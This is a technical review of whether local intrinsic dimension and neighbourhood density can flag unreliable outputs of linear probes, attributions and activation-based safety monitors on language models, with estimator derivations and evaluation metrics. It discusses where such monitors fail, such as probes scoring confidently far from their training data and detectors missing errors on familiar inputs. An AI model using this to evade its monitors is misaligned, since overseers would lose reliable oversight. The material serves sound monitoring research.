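# Local geometry of neural representations as a predictor of when probes, attributions and safety monitors can be trusted

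## What a reliability flag has to predict

A reliability flag is a score that accompanies another tool's output and should be high when that output is likely to be wrong. The tools discussed here read the internal activity of neural networks. Some estimate whether a user's request is harmful or whether a model's answer is true, and others estimate which words of a prompt drove the answer. They can do well on the data their developers tried them on and then fail on other data with no outward sign. One family of proposals bases the flag on geometry. A network turns every input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. How densely known inputs surround that point might show whether the tool's output is reliable.

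### Representations and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 entries.

Suppose a company runs a chat model and wants to know when a request is harmful. It collects a few hundred requests labelled safe or unsafe, runs them through the model, records the representations at one layer and fits an ordinary linear classifier to them. This classifier is called a linear probe, and it is the running example here. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained such probes on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the safe and the unsafe ones. For example, "How can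 I kill a Python process?" is safe, and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. The method averages the activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt and rescales each coordinate to produce one vector x. The probe's score is w·x + b, where w holds one learned weight per coordinate and b is an offset. A score of zero means an estimated probability of one half that the request is unsafe, and the operator can move the threshold from there.

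The score depends only on how far x lies along the direction w. A request can be far from every training prompt in any of the thousands of directions perpendicular to w without changing the score, so the probe can return a confident score in a region where it had no training data. A geometric flag uses the whole vector and can detect this displacement. But much of the displacement may be unrelated to harm, in which case the flag will fire on requests that the probe has classified correctly.

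An attribution scores each part of the input, or each internal component, by how much it contributed to an output. For the Python question, an attribution over words might attribute most of the probe's score to the word "kill". Errors in attributions are harder to establish than errors in probes, because nobody has a label for each word's true contribution. Researchers have to check indirectly, for instance by deleting the word and running the model again.

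An anomaly detector needs no examples of failure. It stores the representations of a reference set of known inputs and scores how much a new input differs from them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) pairs such detectors with a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe, and the detector estimates whether it resembles the training data.

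Any of these can form part of a monitor, a system that watches a deployed model and flags unsafe behaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text monitors, in which a second language model reads the deployed model's inputs and outputs, from activation monitors, which are probes on the deployed model's activations. Probes need far less computation because the deployed model has already computed the activations they read. Google now runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them.

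Proposals for a reliability flag repeatedly use three geometric quantities. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the rate at which the amount of data around a point grows with distance, and can be interpreted as the number of directions in which the data vary there. Neighbourhood density is how closely the reference set surrounds the point. Representations are anisotropic when a few directions hold much of their length or variance. LID and density have a value at each point, whereas anisotropy describes a whole cloud of points, which limits what each quantity can predict.

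### Outputs, layers and directions

The claim that geometry predicts reliability can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Predicting reliability can mean using geometry to identify which individual outputs are wrong. In the running example, the company wants to know whether the probe has misjudged this particular request. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) uses the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of an individual answer's representation to judge whether that answer is true.

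The claim can also be that geometry shows which layer, or which model, a probe can work well on. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) computes one intrinsic dimension per layer from a whole dataset and uses the resulting curve to decide where to train a probe for false answers. Or the claim can concern a direction in activation space, such as a steering vector, which developers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) relates the success of these vectors to how well the training examples agree on the direction.

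These claims are tested on different units. A test on outputs may have thousands of cases. A test on layers has one case per layer, often a few dozen in total, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. Braun's comparison covers 36 datasets, each about one behaviour. A layer's dimension is the same for every request, so it cannot distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. If probes work best where the dimension peaks, a developer knows which layer to probe, but the probe might still get the requests with the highest local dimension in that layer wrong. Only the output-level prediction gives a reliability flag that can run in deployment; the others help a developer choose or discard a tool beforehand.

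### Novelty and error

Even for a single output, most geometric scores measure how unusual the input is, while a flag's user wants to know whether the tool is wrong. A probe can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one. For example, if the company trained its probe only on English prompts, a Swahili request for a bean recipe is unusual, but the probe may well correctly score it as harmless. A harmless request that sounds dangerous may lie close to the harmful training prompts, in which case a density score would rate it as familiar and the probe would wrongly flag it. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of benign prompts written to sound harmful.

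Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the distinction precise for classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They call the inputs that a given model classifies correctly its scope, and argue that a monitor should reject everything outside it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead rejects inputs that come from a different source than the training data, whichever model is used. The paper simulates a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers by giving it the true source of every image. Even when the new images showed classes the classifier had never learned, and so were all misclassified, the detector in most cases missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on images from the same source as the training data. When the new images had brightness changes or similar distortions, the detector also rejected many that the classifier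 had got right.

Scoring detectors on novelty makes this easy to miss. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that papers on OOD detection usually say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but then measure success against an "outlier" label that has no connection to whether the classifier failed. A detector can therefore score well while accepting every mistake the classifier makes on familiar inputs.

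Distance from the training data is also only a proxy for novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on trucks and cars, which may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. The network had no reason to learn what makes dogs different, so the dog's representation may lie close to the trucks', and no distance measure can recover a difference that the representation does not contain. This objection applies to a reliability flag as much as to a novelty detector. The paper's other objection, that an unusual representation does not prove that the input came from a new source, matters less for a flag, because an odd request from an ordinary user can mislead the probe too.

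Novelty can still be useful. Feng and colleagues use it because nobody can label unforeseen failures, and an unfamiliar conversation is at least worth checking. They accept that harmless novelties will set off alarms, and they include a test set of harmless conversations translated into Swahili to count them. They suggest that developers add harmless novelties to the training data as they turn up.

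### Counting what a flag catches

"Positive" means different things for a probe used as a monitor and for a reliability flag on that probe. A positive case for the probe is a harmful request, while a positive case for the flag is any mistake by the probe, whether a false positive or a false negative. For example, a harmful request that the probe misses is a false negative for the probe and a positive case for the flag.

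Suppose the probe classifies 10,000 requests and gets 500 wrong. A flag marks 1,000 of the requests, including 200 that the probe got wrong. The company sends flagged requests to a human reviewer and accepts the probe's classification of the rest.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of the errors that the flag catches | 200 of 500, or 40% |
| False positive rate | share of the correct outputs that the flag hits | 800 of 9,500, or 8.4% |
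| Coverage | share of all outputs that the company accepts | 9,000 of 10,000, or 90% |
| Selective risk | error rate among the accepted outputs | 300 of 9,000, or 3.3% |

The flag catches 40% of the errors, but the error rate among accepted outputs falls by only a third, from 5% to 3.3%, because the flag removes 800 correct outputs along with the 200 wrong ones. That leaves 300 errors among 9,000 accepted outputs. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls these accepted errors silent failures and defines generalized risk as the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, which here is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. The flag does better than flagging 1,000 requests at random, which would catch about 50 errors and leave the error rate at 5%. But a reviewer still has to read five flagged requests, on average,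 to find one mistake, and 300 mistakes go through unreviewed.

The share of flagged requests that are real mistakes depends heavily on how often the tool errs. If the probe had got only 50 of the 10,000 requests wrong, a flag with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 20 errors and raise about 840 false alarms, so the reviewer would find one mistake in roughly 43 flagged requests.

All of these figures describe performance at one threshold, whereas the AUROC summarises performance across every threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If the flag in the example gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.66, counting ties as half. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at thresholds that keep false alarms low enough for operators to handle. *Detecting High-Stakes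 Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data for its chosen type of probe, but its best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test data at a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers therefore often report a monitor's recall at a stated rate of false alarms. For example, Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flags at most 5% of benign validation transcripts.

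The AUROC for errors also ignores how good the underlying classifier is, as Traub and colleagues point out. Jaeger and colleagues show how this can mislead. If a method changes the classifier while adding its confidence score, it may introduce new mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC even though the system has become worse. Selective risk avoids this problem, but *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) notes that a more accurate model has lower risk at a given coverage even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. Comparing flags on the same fixed tool removes both problems, and reporting the tool's own error rate shows readers how many errors there are to catch.

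### Adding to the confidence a tool already has

A probe's score already measures confidence, which is high far from the decision threshold and low near it. Existing systems use this. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and send the cases in between to a language model, and McKenzie and colleagues pass on the conversations whose scores are nearest the median. To be useful, a geometric flag must find errors among the requests that score far from the threshold, because the score already identifies the close calls.

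Evidence from image classifiers suggests that this test is hard to pass. When Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research traditions on the same failures, the classifier's own top probability performed best overall. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) set separate thresholds for an out-of-distribution (OOD) score and the classifier's confidence, and accept an output only if it passes both. The OOD score helped clearly when the new images were very unlike the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

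Suppose that, of the 10,000 requests, rejecting the 1,000 closest to the probe's threshold would catch 250 of the 500 errors, and that the geometric flag picks 300 of those same requests and 700 others. If 20 of the 700 are errors, the yield is 2.9%, about the same as picking at random from the requests not rejected for low confidence. If 140 are errors, the yield is 20%, and the flag is finding mistakes the probe made with confidence. The flag's recall is 40% and its false positive rate 8.4% in both cases, so those two figures are not enough to tell whether it is useful. The comparison also has to be made at equal coverage, because the two scores together reject 1,700 requests, and the probe's confidence alone would catch more errors if the company used it to reject 1,700.

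## Estimating local intrinsic dimension

Developers usually estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at a representation with a short calculation from the distances to its nearest neighbours in a reference set. At the neighbourhood sizes researchers often choose, the estimate for one input has a large random error, and in high dimensions it is also far below the true value.

### Two definitions

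Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point falls within distance r of a representation x. Doubling r doubles F(r) if the data near x lie along a line, quadruples it if they fill a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ if they vary in d directions. For small r, then, F(r) behaves like c·rᵈ, where c depends on how dense the data are near x and the exponent d is the local intrinsic dimension.

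Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the pointwise dimension, which is the limit of

ln F(r) / ln r

as r goes to zero. Putting c·rᵈ into this formula gives d + ln c / ln r. The second term does vanish as r shrinks, but slowly, so the formula is a poor guide at any radius a real dataset can reach.

Michael Houle's definition of LID avoids the leftover term by using the growth rate of F. As Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, state it, the LID at radius r is

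LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r),

and the LID of the point is the limit of this as r goes to zero. It compares percentages: if a 1% larger radius takes in about 9% more of the data, the LID is about 9. For F(r) = c·rᵈ it equals d at every radius. The two definitions agree whenever Houle's limit exists, because r·F′(r)/F(r) is the slope of ln F against ln r. The result need not be a whole number, since real data rarely fill a smooth surface evenly.

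### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Nobody knows F for a network's representations, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel derived the standard estimator in 2004. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₖ be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and assume that the data have constant density inside the ball of radius rₖ. Given rₖ, the other k − 1 neighbours then lie uniformly at random in that ball. The chance that any one of them is within a fraction u of the radius is uᵈ, which corresponds to a probability density of d·u^(d−1). Writing uᵢ for the ratio rᵢ/rₖ, the log-likelihood of the observed ratios is, up to a constant,

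(k − 1)·ln d + (d − 1)·Σ ln uᵢ.

Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives the estimate

d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ ln(rₖ/rᵢ),

where the sum runs over the k − 1 closer neighbours.

In an example with k = 5, request A has neighbours at distances 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00. The four logarithms are 0.223, 0.128, 0.073 and 0.030, which add up to 0.454, so the estimate is 4/0.454, or about 8.8. Request B has neighbours at 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. Its logarithms add up to 0.208, so the estimate is about 19. B's estimate is higher because its first four neighbours are nearly as far away as the fifth. This is typical in high dimensions, where most of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

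Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues derived almost the same formula from extreme value theory in 2015. Their version, which Ma and colleagues use, divides by k instead of k − 1 and gives about 11 for A and 24 for B. The two versions differ by a constant factor when k is fixed, so they rank inputs identically but need different thresholds.

The formula uses only ratios of distances, so if every distance in A's neighbourhood doubles, the estimate remains 8.8. The fifth neighbour is then at 2.00, and the density (the number of points per unit of 8.8-dimensional volume) falls by a factor of 2^8.8, or about 450. Conversely, A and B both have their fifth neighbour at 1.00, so a density score based on that distance is the same for both, although their LID estimates differ by a factor of two. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points that have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance,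 the same mean neighbour distance and the same kernel density (a smoothed count of nearby points), but estimated LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

However, the LID estimate also depends on how isolated the input is. Adding 1 to each of A's distances, which is roughly what happens when a request moves straight away from a compact group of reference points, raises the estimate from 8.8 to about 18. The estimate rises because the distances become more alike, even though the reference data vary in no more directions than before. A high estimate for an input from outside the reference distribution can therefore mean either that the nearby data vary in many directions or that the input is some distance from all of them.

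### TwoNN and Gride

TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Under the same assumptions, the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value t with probability t^(−d), and the estimate from n points is n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁), with one ratio per point. The density has to be constant only as far as the second neighbour, but each point contributes very little information. A's single ratio gives 1/ln(0.88/0.80), or 10.5, but estimates from one ratio vary so much that their expected value is infinite.

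TwoNN has to pool many points, and its original form estimates a single dimension for a whole dataset. *Less is More* (2025) makes it local by applying it to the 128 nearest neighbours of a token's vector. The maximum-likelihood estimator doesn't need this step, so *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* uses it instead of TwoNN to judge individual answers.

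The smallest distances are also the most sensitive to noise. If every representation contains a little random variation in every coordinate, the closest pairs may differ mainly by that noise, and TwoNN then measures the dimension of the noise. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to more distant neighbours. Their estimator, Gride, uses the ratio μ of the distance to the b-th neighbour to the distance to the a-th, with b larger than a. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives its probability density as

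f(μ) = d·(μᵈ − 1)^(b−a−1) / [B(b − a, a)·μ^((b−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function, a standard normalising constant. With a = 1 and b = 2 this reduces to TwoNN. In general no formula gives the best d directly, so software finds it numerically.

Raising a and b makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but it also requires the density to be constant over a larger region. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) addresses this trade-off separately for each point. Schulte and Rügamer instead average six Gride estimates at different scales for the last-token vectors of 10,000 text prompts. The smallest scale uses the ratio of the distances to the second and first neighbours, and the largest uses the 64th and 32nd.

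### Choices that change the number

An LID estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used to compute it, most importantly the number of neighbours k. A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k extends the neighbourhood into regions where the density or the dimension may differ. Whether k is large depends on the size of the reference set. Twenty neighbours are the closest 0.4% of a set of 5,000 points, but the closest 20% of a set of 100, which is too large a share to be considered local.

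Ma and colleagues used random batches of 100 images, with 20 or 30 neighbours, to save computation, although they acknowledge that earlier experiments had found the estimator unstable on samples this small. The detector they trained on the estimates could still separate normal images from ones altered to fool a classifier, and batches of 1,000 improved it further. If a deployed flag uses a fresh random batch each time, the same request can get different scores. A fixed reference set removes that inconsistency, but the scores still depend on which sample of the data was chosen.

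Computation is rarely a reason to keep the reference set so small when the flag scores one request at a time. Comparing a vector of 4,096 entries with 10,000 stored vectors takes about 41 million multiplications, while a model with eight billion weights performs roughly eight billion for every token. Estimating the dimension at every point of a large dataset is much slower. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing all pairwise distances among a million vectors with 800 or more entries took over 24 hours on 40 processor cores.

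For a language model, the developer also has to choose which tokens' vectors to use. Schulte and Rügamer use the last token of each prompt, because only that position has access to the whole prompt in a model that reads from left to right. *Less is More* samples individual tokens. Its main comparison draws 60,000 token vectors from 7,000 text sequences and estimates a dimension at each vector. With last tokens, a neighbour is a similar prompt, while with sampled tokens it may be the same word in another sentence or another word in the same sentence. A probe that reads the average of the last eight tokens, like the one in the running example, needs a reference set of such averages.

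*Less is More* removes duplicate vectors before estimating the dimension, because a neighbour at distance zero makes one of the logarithms infinite and the estimate zero. Duplicates occur in a left-to-right model when two prompts begin with the same words, since their vectors at those positions are identical.

Both *Less is More* and Ma and colleagues use Euclidean distance, although the definition of LID allows others. Multiplying all coordinates by the same constant does not change the estimate, but rescaling each coordinate separately, as the probe in the running example does, can change which points are neighbours and so change the estimate. For vectors of length one, cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) equals half the squared Euclidean distance. Squaring the distances doubles every logarithm in the formula, so with the same neighbours, cosine distance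 gives exactly half the estimate that Euclidean distance gives. Software that returns squared distances also halves the estimate unless the user takes the square root.

Finally, a study may report one value per point or an average. *Less is More* computes a value for every sampled token and then mostly compares dataset means. According to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025), the maximum-likelihood estimate for a whole dataset is the harmonic mean of the local estimates, not the ordinary mean. For A and B the ordinary mean is 14.0 and the harmonic mean is 12.1. The ordinary mean gives too much weight to the very high estimates that small neighbourhoods occasionally produce by chance.

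### Random error at a single point

Schulte and Rügamer note that the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The model behind the estimator also gives the exact error. If each ratio uᵢ falls below u with probability uᵈ, then −ln uᵢ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, and the sum of k − 1 such terms follows a gamma distribution. For k above 3, the estimate then has

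mean = d·(k − 1)/(k − 2),

standard deviation = d·(k − 1) / [(k − 2)·√(k − 3)].

The bias and standard deviation are both proportional to d, so the percentage error is the same in low and high dimensions. With k = 5, the estimate is on average a third too high, and its standard deviation is 94% of the true dimension. The 95% confidence interval for A runs from 2.4 to 19, and the one for B from 5.2 to 42. Two requests in regions of the same dimension would produce estimates at least as far apart as A's 8.8 and B's 19 about 29% of the time, so five neighbours are too few to tell whether A and B differ in dimension.

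The table applies the same calculation to larger neighbourhoods. The last column shows a hypothetical ideal case for a reliability flag, in which the true local dimension is 20 for every output the probe gets right and 25 for every output it gets wrong.

| Neighbours (k) | Standard deviation, as a share of the true dimension | 95% interval when the estimate is 20 | AUROC for dimension 25 against 20 |
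|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 5 to 44 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 26% | 12 to 30 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 10% | 16 to 24 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 19 to 21 | above 0.99 |

In this example, the true dimension would separate right from wrong outputs perfectly, but an estimate from k = 20 neighbours achieves an AUROC of only 0.75. Random error also causes false flags when the company uses a threshold. If every request had a true dimension of 20 and the company flagged estimates above 30, it would flag about 6% of requests at k = 20 but almost none at k = 100.

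Averaging over many outputs hides this error. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong outputs and k = 20, the standard error of each group's mean would be under 1% if the neighbourhoods did not overlap. A gap between 20 and 25 would then be clear, and a paper could correctly report that wrong outputs have a higher mean LID, but the score would still misrank a quarter of the pairs made up of one right and one wrong output.

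A larger k reduces the error only while the assumption of constant density holds, and the figures in the table don't include the error that arises when it fails. As another remedy, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* recommends using the distances among the neighbours as well as their distances from the central point. Twenty neighbours have 190 distances among themselves, but these are not independent, so they add less information than 190 independent distances would. The method also assumes that the dimension changes smoothly from one point to the next.

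### Underestimation in high dimensions

The other main error is that the maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and the shortfall grows with that dimension. Schulte and Rügamer showed this by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, 20 times for each dimension. They found the same bias at every k they tried, so a larger k does not correct it. The estimates barely changed when they held the true dimension at 50 and embedded the data in longer and longer vectors, so vector length was not the cause.

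Kamkari and colleagues provide figures for the maximum-likelihood estimator on uniformly distributed synthetic data:

| Reference points | Neighbours (k) | True dimension | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 30 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 100 | 28 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 200 | 41 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |

Data with 90 true dimensions get a higher estimate than data with 200 because the settings differ. In the lower half of the table, each neighbourhood contains about a quarter of the reference set. Kamkari and colleagues raised k to 1,000 for long vectors mainly because a competing method needed it, which probably put the maximum-likelihood estimator at a disadvantage in those rows. Even with a million points, however, the estimate is only 50 when the true dimension is 90.

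The estimate is too low in high dimensions because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 5,000 reference points evenly fill a ball of radius 1. The 20 nearest neighbours of the centre then occupy a ball of radius 0.004^(1/d), which is 0.58 in 10 dimensions, 0.90 in 50 and 0.95 in 100. In 50 dimensions, about 92% of the points also lie in the outermost 5% of the radius. Their neighbourhoods extend past the edge of the data, where there are no points to count, so the number of neighbours within radius r grows more slowly than rᵈ and the estimator returns an exponent smaller than d. Adding data helps very slowly, because halving the radius of a neighbourhood in 50 dimensions would take 2^50 times as many reference points, or about a million billion.

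For flagging inputs, ranking them correctly matters more than knowing their true dimension, and underestimation does less damage to rankings. Kamkari and colleagues also mixed points from regions of different dimension, such as 10, 80 and 200, and measured how often each estimator put pairs of points in the right order. The maximum-likelihood estimator scored at least 0.999 out of 1 on all 11 mixtures, even where its values were far too low. But ranking was easier in these tests because the regions were well separated and differed greatly in dimension, and the neighbourhoods were large enough to keep the random error small. The bias also shrinks the differences between estimates, which makes smaller differences in dimension harder to distinguish from noise. In the table, doubling the dimension from 100 to 200 raises the estimate by less than 50%. The case for relying on rankings also covers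 only comparisons between points in the same space with the same settings. Schulte and Rügamer dispute that the estimates track the true dimension from one layer to the next.

### Estimators that use a generative model

Another family of methods replaces the neighbours with a generative model, a network trained to produce new samples resembling its data. These methods estimate dimension from how the density of the data changes as random noise is added. If the data vary in d directions inside a space of D coordinates, and the noise has a small standard deviation σ, the density of the noisy data at a data point is proportional to σ^(d−D). Plotting the log density against log σ therefore gives a line with slope d − D, from which d can be calculated. LIDL, an early method of this kind, estimates the slope by training a separate model at each of several noise levels, eight in the comparison by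 Kamkari and colleagues, and fitting a line to the resulting log densities.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, already cover all noise levels in one network. They learn the score s(x), the direction in which the log density of the blurred data rises fastest. Kamkari and colleagues use it in their estimator, FLIPD:

FLIPD(x) = D + σ²·(div s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²),

where div s(x), the divergence, is the sum of the rates at which each component of s changes along its own coordinate. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, show how close this is to a neighbour method. If the score fits the n training points exactly, FLIPD equals a weighted average of their squared distances from x, divided by σ², with weights that fall off as exp(−distance²/2σ²). This works because noise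 of size σ in d directions has an average squared length of d·σ². The noise level thus plays the part that k plays for neighbours, with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one.

On the synthetic data with 900 true dimensions, FLIPD averaged 865, while the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 90. With 100 true dimensions, FLIPD gave an overestimate of 136. Expected simplex skewness also avoided the large underestimates, without a generative model. This neighbour method uses the shapes formed by nearby points instead of the ratios of their distances, and it averaged 899 and 99.5 on the same two datasets. FLIPD did better on a mixture of regions with 10, 30 and 90 dimensions, where its mean error was 1.3, compared with 21.9 for expected simplex skewness.

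FLIPD is fast once a diffusion model has been trained. Kamkari and colleagues report that it takes 0.1 seconds for a small greyscale image and 0.2 seconds for an image in the compressed space of the image generator Stable Diffusion. An older diffusion-based method, which collects tens of thousands of score vectors and counts the directions they span, took over 9,000 seconds for the Stable Diffusion image. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler estimate that needs no derivatives. The method adds noise to an image 32 times and measures the network's average squared error in predicting that noise. At low noise levels, the network can predict the part of the noise that pushes the image off the data surface but not the part that moves it along the surface, so the error approximates the number of directions along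 the surface.

The results depend on the network and the noise level. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced a fully connected network with a UNet, a convolutional design common in image generation, their automatic method for choosing the noise level stopped working and sometimes led to negative dimension estimates, even though the UNet generated better images. Sobieski and colleagues found that their estimate separated malformed from correct images of hands much better at some noise levels than at others.

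Estimators that use a generative model also need many samples when the dimension is high. Seo and colleagues prove that, on smooth surfaces, the bias of FLIPD is at most proportional to σ², while the squared error from having only n samples is of order 1/(n·σᵈ) for the best possible method over a range of noise levels σ. Roughly n·σᵈ samples lie within distance σ. If σ is half the width of the data, each added dimension halves that number, so in 20 dimensions only about one of a million samples lies within that distance. The limit applies to any estimate of the FLIPD value computed from those samples alone, including one that first trains a network on them. To use FLIPD as a flag on a language model, the developer would have to train a network on the model's own representations, and train it again for any other layer, before scoring requests.

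## What the dimension estimates measure in a trained network

In most trained networks that researchers have examined, the estimated dimension of the representations rises over the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates must be measuring something other than the true dimension. This undermines the common interpretation that the network first expands its data and then compresses them. A reliability flag based on these estimates may also mislead, because a high estimate for one request may reflect the length or style of its text and have nothing to do with whether a probe misjudges it.

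### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied the two-neighbour estimator TwoNN to 14 convolutional image classifiers. At each layer, they estimated the dimension separately for seven image categories, using 500 images from each, and averaged the results. In the standard VGG and ResNet families, the average peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network, then fell. In the last hidden layer, where they used about 2,000 training images from all categories, the estimate ranged from about 12 to 25 across networks. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images (the correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94). A network with random weights had a flat profile, so the rise and fall across layers comes from training.

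In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) found a similar early peak in the dimension estimate for transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In the largest protein model, the estimate rose to about 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers, and rose again in the last layers. Information about an image's class or a protein's family was clearest where the estimate was low, just after the peak.

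The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024). They used Gride to estimate the dimension of last-token vectors at every layer of five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors came from 20-token passages, drawn in samples of 10,000 from three text collections. The peak in estimated dimension usually began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. When they shuffled the words, the estimate stayed low at every layer.

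The researchers interpret the peak in dimension as a phase in which the model first forms an abstract representation of the text. Probes for sentence length lost accuracy as the peak began, while probes for word order and coherence reached roughly their best accuracy within it. The accuracy of classifiers for toxicity and film-review sentiment also levelled off within the peak. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better (rank correlation 0.65), although the 15 combinations include only five models.

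The evidence for abstraction comes from the probes, whose accuracy stayed high after the peak, even though the estimated dimension had fallen. A probe can therefore work without a high estimate. Valeriani and colleagues also found abstract information where the estimated dimension was at a low point, whereas Cheng and colleagues found it at the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that differences in method partly explain this disagreement, since the earlier study averaged the vectors of all tokens and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

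### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The proof by Schulte and Rügamer depends on the layers being Lipschitz, which means that for each layer there is a constant L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual connections all satisfy this condition, and so does any chain of them. Standard self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, satisfies it only when the inputs are bounded. This limit matters little in practice, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many inputs.

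Now take a representation x and let y = f(x) be its image in the next layer. Every data point within distance ρ of x ends up within Lρ of y, so the share of the data within Lρ of y is at least the share within ρ of x. If the share near x behaves like c·ρᵈ, the share within distance r of y is at least

c·(r/L)ᵈ = (c/Lᵈ)·rᵈ.

If the dimension at y were a number e larger than d, the share near y would shrink like rᵉ and fall below this bound once r was small enough. The dimension at y is therefore at most d. L affects only the constant factor in the bound, so even a layer that stretches distances greatly cannot raise the dimension. The same argument applies to each layer, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

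The result holds at each point separately, so it also covers data that lie on several disconnected surfaces, such as one for each class of image. To check whether mixing classes could explain the rising estimates, Schulte and Rügamer computed them for single classes in a ResNet-34 and found that they still rose.

A second, stronger argument shows that every representation in every layer of a language model has pointwise dimension zero. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, so any prompt that occurs has some probability p above zero. The pointwise dimension at its representation is the limit of ln F(r)/ln r as r shrinks to zero, where F(r) is the share of the data within distance r. F(r) never falls below p, so ln F(r) stays bounded while ln r goes to minus infinity, and the limit is zero.

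The same argument would also give digital images dimension zero, because their pixels have finitely many possible values. Schulte and Rügamer treat images differently because pixels approximate continuous light, whereas there is no meaningful point halfway between two tokens. Whether or not that distinction holds, an estimate of 20 for a language model can't be the limit in the definition.

### What makes the estimates rise

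Schulte and Rügamer examined the neighbour distances behind their Gride estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what changes the estimates. In the early layers, all the neighbours moved away from a representation, the nearest by about as much as the 64th. Adding a similar amount to every distance raises the estimate, as it did for request A. In later layers, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

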